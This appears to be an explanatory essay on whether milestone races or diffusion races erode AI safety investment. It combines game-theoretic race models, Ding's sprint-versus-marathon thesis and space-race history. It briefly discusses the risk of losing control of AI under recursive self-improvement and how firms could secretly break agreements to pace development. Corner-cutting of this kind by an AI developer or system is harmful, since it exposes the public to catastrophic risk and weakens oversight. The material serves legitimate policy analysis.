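# First-to-milestone races and diffusion races: what each does to AI safety investment

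## Two kinds of technology race

A technology race is a contest in which companies or countries try to get ahead of one another in inventing or using a technology. Some races have a visible finish line, and others have none. Companies and governments now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, and a competitor in a hurry may skip testing that would have caught a danger. It is an open question whether the kind of race affects how much testing competitors skip.

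In July 1955, the United States announced a plan to launch a satellite, but the Soviet Union launched the first one, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. The first successful US satellite, Explorer 1, followed on 31 January 1958. According to NASA's history page *Historical Resources*, Explorer 1 showed that belts of radiation surround the Earth. This was arguably the better scientific result, but the United States was still second to launch a satellite.

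No single date marks when the United States won the race to electrify its factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity supplied just over 50% of the power used in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The dynamo was decades old by then, but owners had held back because it did not pay to scrap a working plant built around steam or water power. Many instead added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The big gains came when new plants gave each machine its own motor, which let builders put the factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity, meaning output relative to capital and labor together, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after three decades of growth below 1% a year, though David and Wright attribute part of this to changes in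 the labor market.

In a *milestone race*, most of the reward goes to whoever first reaches an event that can be announced and recognized. In a *diffusion race*, the reward grows with how widely and how well a competitor uses the technology. The two differ in five properties. The first is whether the win is *declarable*, meaning that outsiders can confirm that it happened, when it happened, and who achieved it.

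| Property | Milestone race | Diffusion race |
|---|---|---|
| Is the win declarable? | Yes: Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | No: only shares and rates that creep up over years |
| When does the reward arrive? | At the event or soon after | Slowly, as users reorganize their work |
| What does the runner-up get? | Little of the prize for being first | A return on its own use, and sometimes the lead |
| Does the contest end? | Yes, though a new milestone may follow | No fixed end |
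| Who judges it? | Onlookers: the public, the press, rival governments, investors | Users and buyers, again and again |

The onlookers in the last row need not have picked the event in advance. Sputnik's launch caught the American public off guard, and NASA dates the start of the space race from it. Many onlookers saw the launch as a milestone in a race only after the Soviet Union had reached it.

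### Ding's sprint and marathon

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws much the same distinction for AI. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the US think tank RAND, he argued that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He said that national security circles see a sprint to be the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In an interview for the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he called this an "innovation sprint". People who hold this view expect the sprint to end within a few years and give the winner a permanent technological lead. Ding prefers the idea of a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades, with "no obvious finish line".

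Ding's case rests on the history of general-purpose technologies, which are technologies such as electricity that have many uses, keep improving, and pay off only once other inventions and working habits develop around them. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the spread of iron machinery across many trades, rather than to inventions in cotton textiles, the usual explanation. In his account, mechanics' institutes helped that spread by teaching ordinary workers, while rival countries had better schools for elite engineers. In the late nineteenth century, the United States put machine tools to work in almost every branch of industry, though it did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. By contrast, Ding told the newsletter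 and podcast ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that the Soviet Union did well at "mission-oriented breakthroughs like Sputnik" but could not computerize its economy at scale.

In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) limited the thesis, which is sometimes stated more broadly, to economic competition. He allowed that looking at who innovates first may be right for prestige and military power. Prestige was a large part of what the Soviet Union gained from Sputnik. Milestone races are therefore real, but the history suggests that they seldom decide which economy leads. The history does not settle anything about safety, since a country could spread a technology widely and carelessly.

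There is also a serious objection to applying this pattern to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts Ding's argument with the view that AGI could speed up its own adoption, which would make the slow spread of earlier technologies a poor guide. Ding concedes this possibility in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, but points to the adjustments that three engineers at OpenAI had to make when they built a software product with no hand-written code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine what engineers did. He argues that a whole economy would take far longer to make such adjustments. One reader replied that this barely engages with the prospect of AI improving massively on a short timeline. This is a fair criticism, because the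 example shows only how much adjustment the AI of that moment required, and better AI might do the cleaning up itself. But factory owners in 1910 were waiting for old equipment to wear out, and a better dynamo would not have sped that up much. The real disagreement is over how far AI can shorten delays of that sort.

### How an undefined goal becomes a finish line

The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point helps explain how anyone could race toward AGI, which has no settled definition and so is harder to recognize than a satellite. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, considers people who gain by making the same choice but cannot talk to each other (Schelling, 1980). Many choices would do equally well, so each person looks for the one that the others will expect everybody to look for. That choice is the focal point, and it works simply because people share it: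 "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

He tested this informally. In one test, players had to pick a meeting place on a map that showed a single house and many crossroads. Eleven chose the house and so met, while four chose crossroads, each a different one. In another, two players had to divide $100 without speaking, and neither would get anything if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 asked for $50. Such games have several equilibria, which are outcomes in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that anything that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead people to expect it, which makes it rational to act on that expectation.

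In a race between companies, it is the onlookers who have a coordination problem. An investor wants to back the company that other investors will treat as the winner, and a talented engineer or a minister is in a similar position. They could all watch for any of a dozen events, but if each expects the rest to watch for AGI, each does best to watch for it too. Companies that depend on these people's money and favor will then aim for AGI. None of this requires a definition of AGI. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) quotes as her favorite definition the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's joke that AGI is "the thing everyone else is talking about", which comes close to describing this mechanism.

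The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, make the best case against treating AGI this way. They argue that the atomic bomb was a proper milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because they think no particular capability threshold matters and economic effects have to wait for diffusion. Events since then support them on the first point, as people have announced AGI's arrival several times and others have not agreed. But a race needs only the expectation of a finish line, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the industry treats AGI as one and that companies have "enormous incentives" to declare it. AGI can therefore be a *focal milestone*, an event that competitors and onlookers come to treat as the finish line without having agreed on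 it, even if it is not declarable. Competitors are then under pressure to be first and tempted to claim the win early, because no outsider can check.

A focal point, in Schelling's sense, should be unique, so a couple separated in a department store cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. AGI has many definitions. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organization that evaluates AI models, gives the common one as matching or exceeding human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also quotes a 1997 definition based on usefulness in industrial and military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toner argues that these differences hardly mattered when AGI was far off. They matter now because AI's abilities are jagged, far above people's at some tasks and below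 them at others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets the next.

Other goals are partly replacing AGI as the finish line. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Toner finds the term as fuzzy as AGI but still useful, because superintelligence is further off. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors, with little or no human direction. The AI company Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that full RSI might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company thought it could come "in the near future". By then, an article had appeared under the title *RSI Is the New AGI*. RSI has one advantage over AGI as a finish line, which is that a company can measure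 how much of its own research AI is doing, though outsiders mostly cannot. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it can't serve as a finish line, because it moves whenever anyone improves on those models.

### What counts as safety investment

*Safety investment* means the time, money, computing power and staff that a developer spends on preventing harm, together with its willingness to delay for that purpose. In practice there are four things to measure:

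- testing time, such as the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it;
- the share of computing power and money that goes to safety work;
- the number of people who do that work;
- willingness to delay, which shows only when waiting costs something.

Measures of safety investment can move in different directions. Take an imaginary company with 400 employees, 40 of them in safety, that tests each model for 12 weeks. It grows to 2,400 employees, 120 of them in safety, and cuts testing to 3 weeks. Its safety staff has tripled, but their share of the workforce has halved from 10% to 5%. If the whole safety staff works on each test, the effort per model falls from 480 person-weeks to 360. The company could truthfully report that its safety staff had tripled, and a critic could truthfully report that effort per model had fallen. If racing to a milestone does harm safety, the harm should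 appear first in testing time and willingness to delay, because testing and delays directly postpone the milestone and hiring does not. All these measures track effort, and a developer can put in a great deal of effort and still build something dangerous.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis to test is that developers will spend less time and money on safety if they believe they are racing to an announced milestone than they would in a race for adoption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses the worry behind this hypothesis. It calls a race to AGI or superintelligence "profoundly dangerous", partly because humanity could lose control of AI altogether. The rival hypothesis is that any reward for speed reduces spending on safety, whatever people call the race.

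In a milestone race, one more week of testing lowers a developer's expected payoff by Δp × (V₁ − V₂), where Δp is the added chance that a competitor reaches the milestone first, V₁ is the value of winning and V₂ is the value of coming second. In a diffusion race, the developer loses a week's returns, plus whatever it would have earned later from customers who leave for good. Either loss can be large. According to the rival hypothesis, only the size of the loss matters, so a race for customers who never switch back would put as much pressure on testing as a race to the Moon.

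The argument that the two kinds of race really differ rests on what a developer gains from the week of testing. A developer that depends on adoption has to keep its users, so an accident costs it future income. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that the long contest is over net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, and that good risk management is an advantage in it. In a milestone race, the winner keeps the title even if harm follows. But a failure before the milestone, such as the explosion of an American Vanguard rocket on its launch pad in December 1957, can lose a developer the race. One would expect milestone racers to guard against whatever might stop them from finishing and to neglect what might go wrong later.

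Few real contests are purely of one type, which makes the hypotheses harder to test. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations and to bring it into the economy. Ding acknowledges in testimony that whoever pioneers a method often has a head start in spreading it. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts American opinion into sprinters, who think the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage; marathoners, who expect gains sector by sector; and skeptics, who fear a bubble. He recommends that Washington plan for the marathon and stay ready to sprint. A single company can also be in both kinds of race at once, with its researchers trying to reach a milestone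 first and its sales staff trying to win customers. It is therefore more useful to ask which reward people were pursuing when they decided to cut or keep a particular safety test than to label a whole industry.

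## How the shape of the prize changes safety effort: the formal models

The formula for what a developer gives up by testing for a week in a milestone race, Δp × (V₁ − V₂), leaves out how competitors react. If one developer cuts its testing, the others become more likely to lose and may cut theirs, which gives the first a reason to cut further. Game theorists look for the equilibrium where this spiral stops. Economists have modeled research races this way since the late 1970s, and models of AI races usually add a disaster that becomes more likely when developers hurry. Modelers choose most of the numbers for illustration, so the models are better for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions than for forecasting.

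### When only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins everything. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is called *enmity*. At e = 1 a team dislikes a competitor's success as much as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins.

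Enmity, e, is the gap between the value of winning safely, V₁ = 1, and the value of coming second, V₂ = 1 − e, so it need not involve any hostility. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits, which affects safety just as lowering e would.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ measures how much capability matters in the race. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, where e measures how much losing hurts, so it gains εse/µ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Teams are therefore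 less careful when there are more of them and when losing hurts more, and more careful when µ is large, because capability then decides the race and cutting corners gains them little.

With µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
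| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams know least, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. The first row shows why. Two ignorant teams both choose complete safety, but a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. If everyone knows everything, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by d in capability and picks a safety level s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the leader can keep it from trying only if s is no higher than d/e. A leader can therefore choose more safety when its lead is larger.

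Adding teams can reduce the danger. If µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows a team down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) attributes this to firms having to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well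 participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the second competitor to deploy AGI gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe ruins both competitors whoever causes it. Each competitor decides whether to go first by comparing the payoff from deploying first (V₁) with the payoff from deploying second (V₂). The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so making it worse doesn't change the difference between them or deter either competitor from going first.

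*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states each choose either to pause or to race toward superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pause by both is stable if they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize. The two papers reach different conclusions because their competitors decide at different times. Tan's competitors are already racing, and each expects the other to deploy, so holding back does not remove the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the states decide before the race begins, and a state that pauses lowers the risk it faces.

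Both papers find that reducing the winner's advantage can ease the pressure to race. In Tan's model, sharing the prize can remove the pressure to deploy at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues include the winner's advantage as an explicit parameter, and when they lower it, the threat of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make states pause together. They also find that states race less when they are unsure that anyone can build superintelligence, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Uncertainty about where the finish line is might similarly weaken the incentive to race.

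### One game with two kinds of prize

In all these models the prize comes at the end. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, add income along the way, so that a single game can represent both a milestone race and a diffusion race. Two developers need W rounds of work to finish. Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and they split it if they tie. In every round they also divide a benefit b from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c each round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. (Here s is a speed, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it was a safety level.)

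If s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000 and W = 100, the rounds pay out 400 in total and the final prize is 96% of all the money on offer, as in a milestone race. If W is instead 1,000,000, the rounds pay out 4 million and the final prize is about 0.25% of the total, close to a pure diffusion race. For two developers who never change their approach, payoffs depend on B and W only through B/W, so keeping W at 100 and cutting B to 1 would give the same answers as the long race. The comparison is therefore between shapes of prize and not just lengths of race.

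In the short race, a developer facing a safe competitor ties if it is safe too. Each then gets half of B, which is 50 per round, plus half of b minus the safety cost, which is 2 − 1 = 1, for a total of 51 per round. If the developer cuts corners instead, it finishes in 67 rounds rather than 100 and takes all of B, which is 150 per round. It also gets 60% of b, or 2.4, because it accounts for 1.5 of the combined speed of 2.5. It keeps this total of 152.4 only if there is no disaster, so cutting corners is the better choice as long as 152.4 × (1 − p) is more than 51, which holds until p exceeds 0.67.

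In the long race, the same calculation gives a safe developer 0.005 + 1 = 1.005 per round and an unsafe one 0.015 + 2.4 = 2.415. Cutting corners is now the worse choice once p exceeds 0.58. Removing almost the whole finish-line prize makes developers only slightly more cautious, and they would still accept an even chance of losing everything.

The two figures are close because the benefit in each round also favors the faster developer. What matters is the ratio between the unsafe and the safe payoff, and this falls only from 3.0 to 2.4 when the prize changes shape. The cost of safety has a lot to do with it. An unsafe developer's larger share of sales is worth 2.4 instead of 2, a modest gain, but a safe developer has to give up half of its 2 to pay for safety. The table shows how the threshold moves when one feature of the game changes at a time:

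| Disaster probability above which cutting corners stops paying | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe competitor, as above | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Safe competitor, and safety costs nothing | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Safe competitor, and buyers detect half of unsafe rounds | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Unsafe competitor | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The third row is the most relevant to diffusion races. Han and colleagues assume that a developer's unsafe work may be discovered, in which case nobody uses its products and it earns nothing that round. If unsafe work is discovered half the time, cutting corners in the long race is worthwhile only when the risk of disaster is below 0.17. In the short race, discovery makes hardly any difference because sales matter little there. The last row shows how one unsafe developer affects another. In a short race, a safe developer with an unsafe competitor gets none of B, so it does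 better to cut corners too unless disaster is practically certain.

Han and colleagues mainly studied which behavior spreads when developers imitate whoever earns most. One of the strategies they considered, the conditional one, starts safe and then copies what the competitor did in the previous round. Without detection, it beats constant corner-cutting when p is above about 0.78 in a short race, but only 0.25 in a long one. Part of this gap comes from how the game handles disasters, which weakens it as evidence that long races are safer. A conditional developer that starts cutting corners in reply to an unsafe competitor runs no risk of its own. When Han and colleagues make one developer's disaster wipe out the other's earnings as well, the long-race threshold rises to 0.50 and the short-race threshold does not change.

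They also found that in the short race, whenever p is above 0.33, developers would earn more if all of them were safe. Between 0.33 and 0.78, everybody cuts corners even though they would all gain from stopping. This range grows with more developers, and with five its upper end is 0.94. In the long race, developers can stay safe even when the risk is so low that they would earn more if they all cut corners. Han and colleagues conclude that governments might then need to encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to the public, so their advice doesn't apply to technologies that can hurt bystanders.

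Two later papers reuse this game. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) had each developer compete only with its neighbors in a network. Unsafe behavior became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, but a regular grid made almost no difference. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a version with the same payoffs per round as the example here.

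### How fast companies go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster companies develop AI when they race than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The slower they go, the more safety research they can draw on when they reach each level of capability. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of the total value at stake. A company a year ahead of two competitors who are tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

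When they race, the companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until the companies chose that pace.

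Two forces make racing companies faster than the common rule would. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removed them one at a time to see how much of the 69-point difference in risk each explains:

- Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule.
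- Removing the other force first, by making each company count all the danger it creates, lowers it from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger acts as though every reward for speed were three times as large. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous AI is, and the contest is the main cause of the gap only if fast development is extremely dangerous. If racing at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, or 44% on average.

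Gan also varied the prize's share of the value at stake. Reducing it from half to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 49%. Making a head start count half as much has nearly the same effect. This could describe a market where customers can switch to a later product, so arriving first helps a company but doesn't decide who leads.

The most unexpected result is that open source could slow the companies to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. If every company published its capability research immediately, both forces would vanish. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also move all three forward together, so each would bear the full danger of its own contribution. Gan calls this an ideal. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which brings back part of the contest, and foreign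 competitors can read what they publish.

Each company in Gan's model devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, so the results don't show that racing reduces investment in safety. They concern speed, and of the usual measures of safety investment they bear only on willingness to delay. When Gan imposed a safety share of 25% on every company, the companies raised capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, taking the extra from what had served customers, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%. The model also leaves out income from customers, so it has no diffusion race. A company that had to give up paying users to do more research might well race less.

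### A race with no finish line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its competitor's capability at a smaller rate β. At any moment, each firm can change how fast its capability grows, up to a maximum speed of 1. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below that level. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

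The firms can either race at full speed or practice *pacing*, which means deliberately holding back capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Which they do depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that summarizes how much racing from the safe level would expose them to disaster:

| Effective hazard | Outcome | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting pacing is not an equilibrium | Below 0.5 |
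| In between | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless is not | Above 1 |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of staying at the safe level. If the hazard costs them less than this, both prefer racing together to staying safe together. The upper boundary is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone while its competitor races. A firm will slow down whatever its competitor does only if the hazard is above this boundary. Since the firms care only about their lost profits, a hazard too low to slow them could still be far too high for everyone else.

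In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leading firm considers slowing down while its competitor keeps racing. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by letting the competitor catch up before racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so racing is slightly better. If the competitor would also slow down and stay at the safe level, slowing down would be the better choice. As in Schelling's games, shared expectations decide which equilibrium the firms end up in, so they may race simply because everyone describes AI as a race.

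Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's new capabilities stay secret for a fixed time before it deploys them, so a firm can break an agreement to pace without being noticed during that time. If g = 0.5 and the delay is six months, a cheating firm gains a lead of three months' full-speed development before its competitor can respond. Above the upper boundary, pacing holds whatever the delay, because neither firm wants to race. In the middle range, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

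Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues', in which knowing competitors' capabilities adds to the danger. The models differ in whether competitors can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how desperate their position is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting and can use it to punish cheating. Gan is pessimistic about voluntary restraint because the companies in Gan's model also cannot respond to each other. Each commits to one speed for the whole takeoff, so it cannot promise to slow down only while the others do. When one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two only cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. Real AI companies can revise their plans every few months, which makes them more like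 Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though they see much less of each other's work than those firms do when nothing is secret.

### Which assumptions do the work

In the models that include a gap between first and second place, a smaller gap makes developers slower or more careful. The gap is enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues', and the prize in Gan's. This result fits the rival hypothesis, since the size of the gap matters in these models and its source does not. Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports the hypothesis, because its firms will race into danger even without a milestone to reach if capability pays well enough.

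The case for a real difference between milestone and diffusion races rests mostly on Han and colleagues' game, where the difference depends on what a careless developer loses when it is caught. A developer caught doing unsafe work loses that round's sales but can still win the final prize, B, so detection lowers the threshold to 0.17 in the long race but leaves it at 0.66 in the short one. If being caught also made the developer lose half of B on average, the short-race threshold would fall to 0.33. A milestone race would therefore be much less dangerous if those who judged it cared how the winner got there. A diffusion race whose users cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones has a threshold of 0.58, which is hardly better than a milestone race.

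The timing of the harm also matters. In Han and colleagues' game, a disaster takes away everything the developer has earned, including B. If the harm came only after the winner had collected the prize, and the winner lost nothing from it, p would drop out of the short-race calculation and cutting corners would be the more profitable choice at any level of risk. In the long race, the developer would nearly always still have future sales to lose. None of these models distinguishes accidents before the finish from accidents after it.

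The models with a finish line also assume that everyone agrees on who has crossed it. In Han and colleagues' game, both developers know that the race takes W rounds, and the prize B goes to whoever completes them first. AGI has no agreed finish line. A company that could collect B by making a convincing claim in round 80 of 100 would have little reason to spend the last 20 rounds on testing.

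## The space race: how firsts were chosen and what deadlines did to safety

The Soviet claim to have launched a satellite was easy to check, unlike a claim to have built AGI, because anyone with a suitable radio could listen to Sputnik. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) listed the satellite's two radio frequencies and the times it would pass over Moscow that day, and gave the periods around sunrise and sunset as the times when readers could see it through binoculars.

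Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, wanted a signal that even "the most dilapidated receiver" could pick up, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, a history by Asif Siddiqi. One of his engineers insisted on adding a high-frequency transmitter so that people all over the world could hear the satellite, although many colleagues feared that this would delay the launch. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs printed the frequencies months in advance. Nearly any amateur could receive the signal, according to *Sputnik 1's 60th Anniversary is October 4* (2017) from ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs. The National Park Service's *The Shock of Sputnik* recounts that other operators recorded the beeps, and Americans heard them at home on radio and television within hours.

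Korolev gave up the scientific work planned for his first satellite so that he could be first to launch one. The satellite he had originally proposed weighed more than a tonne and fell behind schedule. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) describes how his team switched to an 83-kilogram sphere that was essentially a radio transmitter. Some members of the commission in charge of launches objected to including a satellite at all. Korolev got his way by offering to refer the question of "national priority", meaning the credit for being first, to the Soviet leadership. He then moved the launch from 7 October to 4 October because an American was about to give a conference paper in Washington with "satellite" in its title. Korolev took this as a sign that the United States was about to launch, although the KGB had found no evidence that it was.

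Korolev did not hurry the launch itself. According to The Space Review, he told his engineers that he would stop the tests if they had "even the tiniest doubt", and one of his deputies remembered the preparations as slower than usual. Korolev could have lost the race if the rocket blew up, but not by leaving instruments off the satellite. This is what we would expect if people in a milestone race protect whatever they need to reach the milestone and cut back on the rest.

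Neither government expected the public's reaction. *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (The Moscow Times, 2017) quotes the rocket engineer Boris Chertok, who said 50 years later, "We did not expect this reaction at all." President Eisenhower played the launch down, but many Americans took the size of Soviet rockets as proof that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology and could reach them with nuclear weapons. The NASA historian Erik Conway told Scientific American that the United States was actually ahead, and that its rockets could be smaller because its better electronics allowed smaller warheads.

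The outcry encouraged Soviet leaders to follow up quickly. Sputnik 2 went into orbit a month later with a dog, Laika, on board. The flight counted as another first, even though engineers had not provided any way to bring Laika back and she died within hours.

From then on, officials and the public compared the two countries' progress in space. By January 1960 the CIA was tabulating American and Soviet achievements, field by field. In a US government survey reported in October 1961, after Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space, 78% of people in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7% thought the United States was. People still call alarm about falling behind a rival a "Sputnik moment", including in arguments about AI.

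### How the Moon became the prize

NASA's interest in landing people on the Moon predated Kennedy's. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record that George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, recommended a lunar landing as the long-range goal because it would be "easier to sell". Under Eisenhower, NASA planned to get there between 1970 and 1975. Kennedy at first declined to go much faster and approved only a modest increase in NASA's budget, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. Gagarin's flight on 12 April 1961 reopened the question, but Kennedy still hesitated because the expected cost was more than $20 billion. He turned to his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, a week after the flight, at the time of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating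 NASA's Priorities*.

In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landed on the Moon, or a crewed landing and return. He also asked whether any other program "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He asked about cost, types of rocket, whether people were working 24 hours a day, and whether the country was making its maximum effort, but not about scientific value or the risk to crews.

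Wernher von Braun, who led the development of NASA's large rockets, answered nine days later. In von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, the odds look like this:

| Goal | US chance of being first | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | Not good | Soviet Union in 1961, United States in 1964 |
| Radio transmitter landed gently on the Moon | "Sporting chance" | Soviet Union at any time, United States in early 1962 |
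| Crew sent around the Moon | "Sporting chance" | United States in 1965–66, Soviet Union possibly in 1962–63 |
| Crew landed on the Moon and brought back | "Excellent chance" | United States in 1967–68, with a crash program |

The United States chose a Moon landing largely because it could win that race. The landing was the hardest goal, but it offered the best odds because it required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. Neither country had anything like it, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets gave little advantage.

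The earlier Soviet date for a trip around the Moon depended on lower safety standards. NASA required every crewed mission to be able to abort and bring its crew home safely. Von Braun thought that the existing Soviet rocket could not carry a capsule that met this requirement, but that the Soviets could waive it and send one man, which would put them about three years ahead. A landing needed a rocket the Soviets did not have, and waiving safety requirements could not make up for that. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose more safety when capability matters more in deciding the winner, and a Moon landing was much closer to that case than a trip around the Moon. There is no sign that anyone in Washington chose the landing for this reason.

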